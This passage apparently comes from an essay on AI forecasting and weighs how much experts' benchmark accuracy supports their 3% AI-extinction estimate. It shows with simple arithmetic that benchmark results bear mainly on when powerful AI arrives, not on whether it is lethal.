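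Experts underestimated AI on the benchmarks less than superforecasters did, but this gives only limited support to the AI experts' 3%. An extinction forecast combines the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone, and benchmarks bear mainly on the first. In 2026 LEAP's median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognize AGI before 2100. If the XPT's superforecasters thought much the same, raising that chance to 100% would lift their extinction estimate only from 0.38% to about 0.48%. For this correction alone to raise their estimate to 3%, they would need to have originally given powerful AI about a 13% chance of arriving. An early arrival might also make AI more dangerous, but benchmark scores don't test whether it would.
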